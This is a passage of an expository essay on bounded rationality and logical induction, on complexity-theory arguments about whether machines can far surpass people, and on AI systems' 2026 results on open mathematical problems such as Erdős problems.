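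### When is more thought worth its cost?

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) turns the π question into a decision. You can choose a certain payoff of 0.6 or a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The only way to choose using standard decision theory is to compute the digit. Most people would take the 0.6, because the digit seems to be worth 0.5 on average.

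If the digit is nearer, you might be able to calculate it, and then you have to decide whether that is worth the trouble. Such reasoning about reasoning is called metareasoning. Suppose you can take either 60 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 1. A hurried calculation takes 5 cents' worth of your time and gives the right digit nine times out of ten.

1. Without calculating, you take the 60 cents.
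2. If the hurried calculation gives a 1, the ticket is worth 90 cents to you. If it gives a 0, you take the 60 cents. The two results are equally likely, so you get 75 cents on average. That is 15 cents more than before, so the calculation is worth 5 cents.
3. You could now spend another 5 cents on a careful check that is always right. If your first result was a 1, checking raises the average from 90 cents to 96. If it was a 0, checking raises the average from 60 cents to 64. So you should check a 1 but not a 0.

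Chess programs use simple versions of this idea to decide how far to look ahead. It also works well with "anytime" algorithms, which can give an answer whenever they are interrupted and improve it if they have more time.

Metareasoning also takes time. Our example was easy because it involved only two calculations. In chess, working out exactly which lines of play are worth examining may be harder than choosing a move. We could ask whether that effort is worthwhile, but answering would require another level of reasoning. Good suggested a fairly simple procedure for chess that was far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian argue that if we look at one decision at a time, it is hard to justify stopping at a procedure like his.

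### The best program for a given machine

Their solution is to choose a program in advance, rather than choosing the best action or the best series of thoughts each time. A program is bounded optimal for a machine M and a set of environments E if no other program that M can run does better there:

l_opt = arg max(l ∈ L_M) V(l, M, E)

L_M is the set of all programs the machine can run. V(l, M, E) is the average score that program l earns when M runs it in those environments, including any penalty for being slow. Some program always meets this definition, because a real machine can hold only finitely many programs.

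Tournament chess shows why speed has to be part of the definition. A program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find a perfect move, but it would run out of time and lose. Russell and Subramanian call a pattern of behaviour feasible if some program on a given machine can produce each action when it is needed, and far fewer patterns are feasible than computable.

They also work through an example of a machine that sorts letters and has to choose a bin for each one before the next arrives. It can use three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it runs several, it uses the best answer it has when time runs out. The table gives the average reward for four programs. In the last column, the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within 10 seconds.

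| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 10 seconds | Random deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| All three, fastest first | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The most accurate procedure is the best choice when 10 seconds are always available, but not when the deadline is random. With a random deadline, no order of the three procedures earns more than 0.25.

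Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, which lets a program use a machine that is faster by some constant factor to match the best program on the original machine. A single program can meet this standard for any deadline. It runs the best procedure for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it will always have finished by the deadline a procedure at least as good as any the original machine could have completed.

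For harder tasks, the definition gives little help in finding the best program. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must be the best, but Russell and Subramanian could not say which. The machine's designer has to search for it, instead of the machine.

The definition doesn't help with our question about π either. If the only task is to name the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, the best program just prints the right digit, and nobody knows which program that is. Averaging over the ten possible digits instead would assume that one in ten is a reasonable probability, which is what we wanted to explain. Bounded optimality is more informative about large families of questions, because a small program can't store all the answers.

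Like AIXI's definition, bounded optimality keeps the agent separate from its environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can modify.

### A market in mathematical statements

When Yitang Zhang proved his result about gaps between primes in 2013, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, but they knew of no principle for deciding how much more confident to be. Their theory, logical induction, concerns a reasoner that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day as it receives a slowly growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a Peano arithmetic proof of at most n characters.

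"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If a share in Goldbach's conjecture is priced at 98 cents, the reasoner gives the conjecture a probability of 98 per cent and will buy or sell shares at that price.

A trader is a program that takes the day number and all the prices so far as input and places orders. It is efficient if its number of steps on day n is at most some polynomial in n.

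Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From that day on, it pays 50 cents for something worth a dollar, so its profit grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say such a trader exploits the market. More exactly, we value its holdings in every way logically compatible with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit.

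A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares this with the older betting argument, in which you were irrational if anyone could take your money. Under the new standard, you are irrational only if a reasonably fast program with "finite risk tolerance" could take an unlimited amount of it.

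Shares in a statement can have value even if nobody ever proves or refutes the statement. If a share in the continuum hypothesis costs 20 cents and a share in its negation costs 30, a trader can buy one of each for 50 cents. One of the two statements must be true, so together the shares are worth a dollar. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only when a proof arrived would merely predict what is provable. If holdings are instead valued in every way compatible with what has been proved so far, the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 in the long run, even if neither is provable.

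Garrabrant and colleagues also require a trader's orders to change continuously as prices change, because some sentences refer to the market. For example, a sentence might state that its own price is below 50 cents. At a price of 40 cents the sentence is true and buyers profit, while at 60 cents it is false and sellers profit. A trader that switched suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. If its orders change continuously, a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

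### What a logical inductor learns

Most of the theory's results are proved by showing that a trader could profit if the result were false. If a price kept swinging below 40 cents and back above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high, and make at least 20 cents each time. So every price eventually settles. The prices of theorems settle at a dollar and those of refutable statements at zero, and the final prices obey all the standard rules of probability.

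A logical inductor can also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. For example, a very slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. We could prove it for any particular input by running the program, but that might take thousands of years. If the price on day n of the statement "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" were below 90 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect the dollar. The trader would never risk more than a dollar at a time, and its profits would grow without limit. The price on day n must therefore approach a dollar as n grows, however much later the proof comes.

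Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy's view of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating results without rigorous proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

For distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches a sensible 10 cents, as long as no efficient trader can pick out digits that are more or less likely than usual to be 7s. If the price stayed near 15 cents, a trader could make money by selling.

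A logical inductor never becomes certain of a statement it cannot prove. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the probability the inductor assigns to that statement settles somewhere between 0 and 1. But it learns to expect no contradiction among proofs up to a given length, even when there are far too many to check. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable in Peano arithmetic, its probability will also stay below 1, however many even numbers anyone checks. We might want a reasoner to become certain of every such conjecture as it sees more examples, but Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can do this and also end up with logically consistent beliefs.

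### How expensive is it?

Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor is something an ordinary computer could run, given enough time and memory. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm:

1. List every efficient trader, by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit.
2. Limit how much each trader can lose, by scaling down any order that might exceed its budget.
3. Combine them into one large fund, in which traders later in the list have less and less weight. On day n, only the first n traders take part. The fund can never lose more than $2.
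4. Find prices at which the fund's orders for the day would earn it at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements are true. Such prices exist because orders change continuously.

The fund's total profit is then less than a dollar. Because the fund holds a fixed share of every trader's orders, it would make unlimited profits if any trader in the list did, so no trader in the list can.

The fourth step is extremely slow. The algorithm tries lists of prices one at a time and tests each against every combination of true and false for the statements the fund might trade. With 300 statements, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also can't select which questions to spend more computation on, so it doesn't replace metareasoning.

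### Learning which advice to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar idea to decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. In each round it picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives the reward. It can consult a collection of programs called hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

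- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known reward x or the value of a distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises exactly x. That promise always holds, so the agent must eventually estimate at least x. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, following it earns 0.5 on average, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. Further hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent therefore has to estimate at least 0.5 or x, whichever is larger, and its rewards have to match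 its estimates. It can only do this by learning to take x when x is more than 0.5 and the digit when x is less, apart from increasingly rare mistakes.

The agent can do this by holding an auction in each round. Hypotheses bid the reward they promise, but cannot bid more money than they have. The winner decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so it can eventually bid again.

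This takes far less computation than logical induction. If the hypotheses may take up to g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs only slightly more than g(t) steps. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable, much as the program in the time hierarchy theorem needs slightly more time than the programs it outdoes. But the computation per round is low because the agent can add new hypotheses very slowly. If it considered log₂ t hypotheses in round t, it would consider only about 20 after a million rounds. If it started with the shortest programs, it would have reached only those about four bits long. A designer could supply a better list, but then much of the agent's ability would come from the designer.

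The theory also covers a case where knowing everything is impossible even with unlimited computation. An agent can choose half a dollar or a box, which contains a dollar if the agent's program chooses the half dollar and is empty otherwise. If the agent knew it would choose the half dollar, it would know that the box was full and choose the box instead. If it knew it would choose the box, it would know that the box was empty and choose the half dollar. So no agent can both know what it will choose and always choose the better option. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the half dollar almost every time.

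### How much do these theories tell us?

Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality make real progress on the π question. Both describe good reasoners that don't know all of mathematics, and both come with algorithms. But their guarantees apply only in the long run. We can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days and it will still be a logical inductor, so it could price "1 + 1 = 2" at three cents for a billion days. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agent need not start out with sensible bets on π either.

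They also warn against hoping for a theory that could tell us the best way to use ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, because "such a theory cannot exist". For any single question, some program does best simply because it happens to contain the answer. A useful standard therefore has to cover many questions, and a reasoner can meet it while being badly wrong about the one we care about.

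*ARCHES* also points out that logical induction doesn't yet put an upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computation can do, or usefully estimate how much computation such a reasoner needs for a task. A mathematician therefore can't use logical induction to predict how much sooner a faster machine would settle an open problem.

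## Do computational limits stop a machine from far surpassing people?

A machine that can't solve all of mathematics could still be far better at it than any person, though some writers doubt that computational limits allow this. If the problems worth solving get much harder as they get larger, a machine with a million times our computing power might be only slightly ahead of us, and a machine that tried to improve itself would gain less with each step.

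### The arithmetic of self-improvement

Ramez Naam makes this case in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* by analogy with chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard. Solving the exact equations is hopeless for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods, which are also the least accurate, take about N² steps for a system of size N. Naam then supposes that designing a mind is an N² problem too.

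Naam concluded in his original post that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern Branwen quotes the post in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and objects that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam had divided by the square root of 2 where he should have multiplied. In his updated post, the successor is 40 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the next gains 19 per cent, and the gains keep shrinking until intelligence levels off at twice that of the first AI.

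Naam doesn't spell out his assumptions, but we get his figures if we call the team's intelligence 1 and assume the following:

- Every designer works for the same fixed period, and one of intelligence L does L units of work in that time.
- Designing a mind of intelligence L takes L²/4 units of work.
- Every designer starts from scratch.

| Designer | Designer's intelligence | Successor's intelligence | Gain |
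|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| First AI | 2 | 2.83 | 41% |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 3.36 | 19% |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 3.67 | 9% |

The series creeps towards 4, because a mind of intelligence 4 does four units of work, just enough to design its equal.

Branwen points out that this ceiling depends on resources staying fixed. If the AIs had a hundred times as much hardware and could use all of it effectively, the ceiling would be 400. If the hardware doubled with every generation, there would be no ceiling, and intelligence would eventually double with every generation. The ceiling also disappears if each designer builds on the work already done. Raising intelligence slightly above L then takes L/2 units of work for each unit gained. The designer does L units of work per period, so it gains two units of intelligence every period for as long as the pattern holds.

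*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers such cases with the equation Ȧ = kAʳ, where A is an AI's capability, Ȧ is how fast it grows and k is a constant. Growth is steady if r = 0 and exponential if r = 1. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. In one model borrowed from economics, with hardware held fixed, r is 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much research speeds up with extra labour and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, growth is faster than exponential even though every idea is harder to find than the last. In that model, A measures how efficiently an AI uses its hardware, not how intelligent it is, and complexity theory doesn't give values for λ or β.

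Naam's argument about speed is stronger. The same paper shows that explosive growth requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero. In *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, the novelist William Hertling (2014) gives a practical reason to doubt that this time could shrink so far. If an AI tries 1,000 improvements to itself, and each takes 12 hours to train and test, one round takes 1.4 years unless the AI has enough computers to run several tests at once.

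Naam also cites Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. That feedback loop did not accelerate progress, and the doubling time stayed roughly constant. A constant doubling time is still exponential growth, with no sign of the ceiling in the table. However, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

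### Work that never runs out

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, drew a milder conclusion from complexity theory in *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, a 2018 Scientific American article responding to fears of mass unemployment. In the 1960s, NASA still employed people to do arithmetic. Machines took over that work, but NASA now employs far more programmers and mathematicians than it ever had human calculators, because each gain in computing power brought new problems within reach. Since some problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, Myhrvold reasoned, the people who work at that boundary "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now.

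There will always be harder problems, but people won't necessarily be the ones who work on them, because a problem that is hard for every computer is hard for us as well. Myhrvold himself doesn't expect complexity to keep machines below the human level. According to Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025), he thinks they will reach it after at least one more "miracle" that would let them invent an abstract concept and reason about it.

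### The argument step by step

Branwen fills in the steps that would turn remarks like these into an argument against powerful AI in general:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes, such as the NP-complete problems.
2. Such tasks are solvable only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
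5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, so do all of them together.
8. The arrival of intelligent machines will therefore make little difference in the long run.

He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks that each of the first five is doubtful or false.

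The first weakness is that a task belongs to a hard class because of its worst cases, or because we insist on a perfect answer. Quicksort, a common method for putting a list in order, needs about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million names in the worst case. It needs only about 28 million when the names start in random order, and programmers use it all the time.

Researchers have solved very large cases of the travelling salesman problem exactly. The record that Branwen cites, a shortest route through 85,900 points, dates from 2006. In 2025 William Cook (not the Cook of Cook's theorem) and colleagues found a walking route around 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no route is shorter. Researchers can handle many more points if they accept a near-perfect answer. By 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the best possible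 one, equivalent to less than five extra kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre trip.

They could know this without knowing the best tour, because they had a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than. A simple way to get one is to add up the distances from every city to its two nearest neighbours and halve the total. Any tour links each city to two others, which can't be closer than its two nearest neighbours, and halving corrects for counting each link twice. Researchers use much tighter bounds based on similar reasoning.

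Protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a stubborn problem, can also be approximated well. A typical protein has far too many possible shapes to search them all. *Introductory Notes* (2026), from the journal *Dædalus*, describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes from data instead of simulating the physics, and how the team released predictions for over 200 million proteins. Natural proteins have evolved to fold reliably, so AlphaFold didn't have to solve the worst cases.

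Approximation helps less in mathematics, because even one false step in a thousand makes a proof invalid. Håstad's theorem also shows that for some problems, finding an approximate answer can be as hard as finding an exact one. Mathematicians have more to gain from methods that give exact answers and are usually fast.

### How a SAT solver avoids most of the search

Programs for 3-SAT and similar problems, called SAT solvers, are the best example. Suppose a problem includes these conditions among many others:

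- not a, or b
- not b, or not e, or c
- not b, or not c

A solver guesses that e is true. It then guesses values for twenty variables that don't appear in these three conditions, and finally guesses that a is true. The first condition now forces b to be true. Since b and e are both true, the second forces c to be true. But the third doesn't allow b and c to be true together, so the solver has to change at least one of its guesses.

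A simple search would set a to false and continue. Later, each time it changed one of the twenty other guesses, it would try a again and run into the same clash, perhaps 2²⁰ times, or about a million. A modern solver traces the forced values back to the guesses that caused them. Only the guesses for a and e caused the clash, so it adds a new condition, "not a, or not e". From then on it sets a to false as soon as e is true, whatever the other twenty variables are. Solvers also tend to guess next at variables involved in recent clashes, which helps them find the difficult parts of a problem early.

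Branwen quotes results that Jussi Rintanen published in 2012 for planning tasks translated into SAT. One task, about satellites, had nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. The number of possible combinations has about six million digits. Rintanen's planner found a solution in 14.5 seconds and never had to undo a guess.

Much smaller problems can be too hard for the same methods. With random 3-SAT conditions, about 4.3 for each variable, a solver can fail to show that no solution exists even when there are only several hundred variables. The formulas about pigeons and holes are harder still. Every condition that a standard solver learns follows by resolution, so Haken's theorem applies and the work grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Solvers do well when a problem has structure they can exploit, and the problems people care about often do.

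### Faster machines and small advantages

Even when problems get harder at the same rate for two agents, one agent may be much faster than the other. Branwen argues that better code, specialized chips and more hardware can increase speed by many orders of magnitude, so the best agent may solve problems several times larger than its rivals can.

That is true when the work grows polynomially. When it grows exponentially, Naam has a point, because even a millionfold speed-up lets an exhaustive search handle only about twenty more switches. A better method helps more. In the time a computer takes to try every setting of 40 switches, it could solve 3-SAT problems with about 100 variables by using the algorithm that takes 1.307ⁿ steps, ignoring smaller factors. If machines far surpass people on problems like these, it will probably be because they find better methods.

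A small advantage can also bring a large reward. Branwen's example is chess, where players have numerical ratings and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, and the top program of 2016 had 3358. The usual formula predicts that the program would score

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

points per game. If it won 94 per cent of games and lost the rest, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Real games often end in draws, and ratings for programs and people come from separate lists, so this is only an illustration.

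Small advantages also build up in mathematics, even though there is no opponent. A reasoner that makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps completes a hundred-step argument without error about 37 per cent of the time. If it cuts its error rate to 0.1 per cent, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. For a thousand-step argument, the same improvement raises its chance of success from about 1 in 23,000 to 37 per cent.

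Diminishing returns needn't prevent large effects, as animal brains show. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and a person has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but people still ended up in control of the planet.

Anyone with the hardware can also copy software, an advantage unrelated to complexity. Training a champion Go player takes 15 years or more, and only a few of the many children who start get that far, whereas copying a champion program takes minutes. Hertling agrees with Naam that no AI will become godlike overnight, and he expected copying to matter more than self-improvement. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers today will need about 100 in ten years and one in twenty years.

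### Chess, Go and the limits we share

Myhrvold cited chess and Go as the most impressive things AI had done so far. Branwen notes that they are awkward examples for his argument, because both games have the kind of computational hardness that was supposed to keep people employed. The time needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. Go on larger boards is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and the ordinary 19-by-19 board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions.

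Despite these limits, Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and to estimate who was winning, so it examined only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Nobody knows how far its moves were from perfect. AlphaGo only had to play better than Lee on one board size, whereas the theorems are about perfect play on boards of every size.

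Its successors can still play terribly in unusual positions. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a strategy that another program had discovered. The strategy led to positions that were rare in the losing program's training. So a program can be far better than people in typical cases but worse in rare ones, which an opponent may deliberately look for.

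In a passage that Branwen quotes, Scott Aaronson explains why P ≠ NP doesn't give people an advantage over machines. If it is true, it limits every ordinary computer, and plausibly human brains just as much. To overpower us, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us, not a way to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

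Anyone who argues from complexity theory that machines cannot far surpass people would therefore have to show that people are already close to the limit. Chess players in 1990 were not close to it, and neither were mathematicians in 1960, when Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method of multiplying two n-digit numbers could do much better than the school method's n² steps. Within a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, had found a method that takes only about n^1.6 steps.

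### Where hardness does bite

Cryptographers create hard problems on purpose. A random 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need around ten trillion years to try them all, and a machine a million times faster would still need ten million. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far more than a machine could test with a year of the Sun's energy. These figures assume that the cipher has no shortcut, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in everyday use.

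One old encryption method, the one-time pad, has been proven unbreakable. It adds a secret random digit to each digit of a message, and those random digits are never reused. Every message of that length is then equally compatible with what an eavesdropper sees, so no amount of intelligence or computing power would help the eavesdropper work out which one was sent.

Keys have to be well chosen, though. In 2012 researchers found that many devices on the internet had public keys that shared a prime factor with another device's key, because the devices picked their primes with too little randomness. Suppose one key is 8,633 and another is 8,989. Factoring either takes some work, but Euclid's method finds their common factor, 89, in three divisions, with remainders of 356, 89 and 0. Dividing each key by 89 then gives the other factors, 97 and 101.

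An attacker can also avoid the mathematics, so a machine that couldn't break a cipher might still be very good at stealing the key. Branwen lists methods that documents leaked by Edward Snowden attributed to the US National Security Agency, such as stealing keys and intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware in them.

Chaotic systems are a different kind of obstacle, because predicting them takes information that a faster computer doesn't supply. Suppose you take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and discards the first one. If you know only the first 50 binary digits of the starting number, you can't tell where between 0 and 1 it will be after 50 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely gives you only about ten more steps. Weather is more complicated, but small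 errors grow in a similar way, which is why nobody can give a reliable day-by-day forecast for next season. John von Neumann thought the answer was to control unstable processes instead of predicting them, but so far nobody has managed that with the weather.

Simulating quantum systems exactly is hard because their descriptions are so long, as with the 28 electrons in a unit of table salt. For many such systems, quantum computers could simulate changes over time without writing out the description. They probably couldn't find the lowest-energy state of every system quickly, because in the worst case that problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. Chemists seldom need exact answers, so a machine with better approximations could still far surpass us at these problems.

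### Is it too hard to learn to be human?

A different argument is about whether such a machine can be built at all. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that no feasible method can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her data have no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs to find a program, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If two out of ten possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, chance is 20 per cent. Her method is allowed to fail to find such a program most of the time.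 They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides samples of a string of bits x paired with a single bit y, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The argument then goes as follows:

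1. Suppose some method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and give the samples to the method.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats chance. If none exists, nothing it finds can do noticeably better than chance.
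5. The test therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, which contradicts its hardness.

The contradiction depends on the usual conjecture that no fast method can solve NP-hard problems, even if it makes random choices. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof would work just as well for tasks that are plainly learnable. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct label for a photograph", so the proof would also show that no program can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that programs have labelled well since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures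 from dark ones.

He argues that the mistake is in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof allows samples from any source that a fast program can generate. One such source might produce each "behaviour" with a cryptographic function whose output is designed to look random. A method could fail on that source and still learn from people, whose behaviour is highly structured. For example, someone learning to predict human chess moves can rule out illegal ones. The theorem shows that no fast method learns from every such source, and computer scientists had known something similar since the 1980s.

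One might try to repair the proof by noting that people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard cases too. Guerzhoy answers that the task may become much easier if the data include the written working, and unnatural if they don't. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret one-time pad, but that has little bearing on whether a machine could learn to think. A successful repair would also have to define human-like behaviour exactly and deal with learning methods whose design happens to suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like intelligence is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

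His objection seems decisive against the proof as published. Even a repaired proof would be about imitating people, and a machine doesn't have to imitate people to surpass them. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. A system that attempts proofs and checks them with Lean can similarly learn from its own successes and failures, even if no person would have tried the same steps.

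## What have AI systems done with open problems, and is that solving mathematics?

In the December 2025 Live Science article *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that no AI system had told mathematicians anything interesting that they didn't already know. He had good reason to be wary. That October, an OpenAI executive had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left many hundreds of them. *AI and Math State of the Art* explains that the model had in fact found ten existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant that he personally knew of no solution.

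In the same article, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that within a few years AI systems would attempt thousands of conjectures and solve some, including a few famous ones. That happened in less than a year. The table lists the main results of 2026 outside complexity theory, so it leaves out the refutation of ETH and the work on VP versus VNP and matrix multiplication.

| Result | Time | Cost | Successes | Checking |
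|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem (May) | unknown | unknown | 1; number of problems tried unknown | nine mathematicians vouched for it; Lean proof came later |
| Astra's ten problems (August) | unknown | about $2,000 of tokens, without failed attempts | 10; number tried unknown | Lean proofs; experts still studying them |
| FrontierMath Erdős (September) | 15 and 16 hours | $218 and $247; about $20,000 with failures | 2 of 68 | Lean proofs |
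| Navier–Stokes (September) | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | roughly $6–10 million | 1 of the 6 Millennium problems then open | Lean proof; mathematicians accept it but find it hard to read |
| OpenAI's October release | about 3 hours of reasoning each | unknown | 372 of about 4,000 | 127 had Lean proofs at first; 3 papers withdrawn |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | about six weeks | unknown | 1 | Lean proof, certified by two organisations; no full readable version yet |

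### Points, colours and sums

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs, because most points have four neighbours at that distance and each pair involves two points. A finer grid with neighbouring points 1/5 of a unit apart has about 6n pairs, because most points are one unit from 12 others (5² equals 3² + 4² as well as 5² + 0²). Erdős used still finer grids to get more pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any fixed δ above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) when n is large enough.

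On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements that break this limit for some fixed δ. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement is small for ordinary numbers of points, since n^0.014 only reaches 2 when n is about 3 × 10²¹, but it disproves the conjecture. OpenAI sent the proof to outside mathematicians, and nine of them signed a companion paper about it. One was Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal, probably the most prestigious prize in mathematics, two months later. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, he had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself.

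On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from an early version of its model Astra. One of them, another Erdős problem, concerns joining every pair of points in a group with a coloured line so that no triangle has three sides of the same colour. With two colours this is possible for five points but not six, and with three colours for sixteen but not seventeen. Astra proved that the largest possible number of points grows faster than exponentially as we add colours. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that nobody had made progress on the main question in any of the ten problems for at least a decade. It puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 of tokens, at the public price of an existing model. AI companies charge by the token, which is a fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes. OpenAI's wording gives the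 $2,000 as the total, although Willison (2026) took it to be the cost of each problem.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a better idea of what such results cost because it includes the failures. Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the most significant and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems still open, and he picked 68. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

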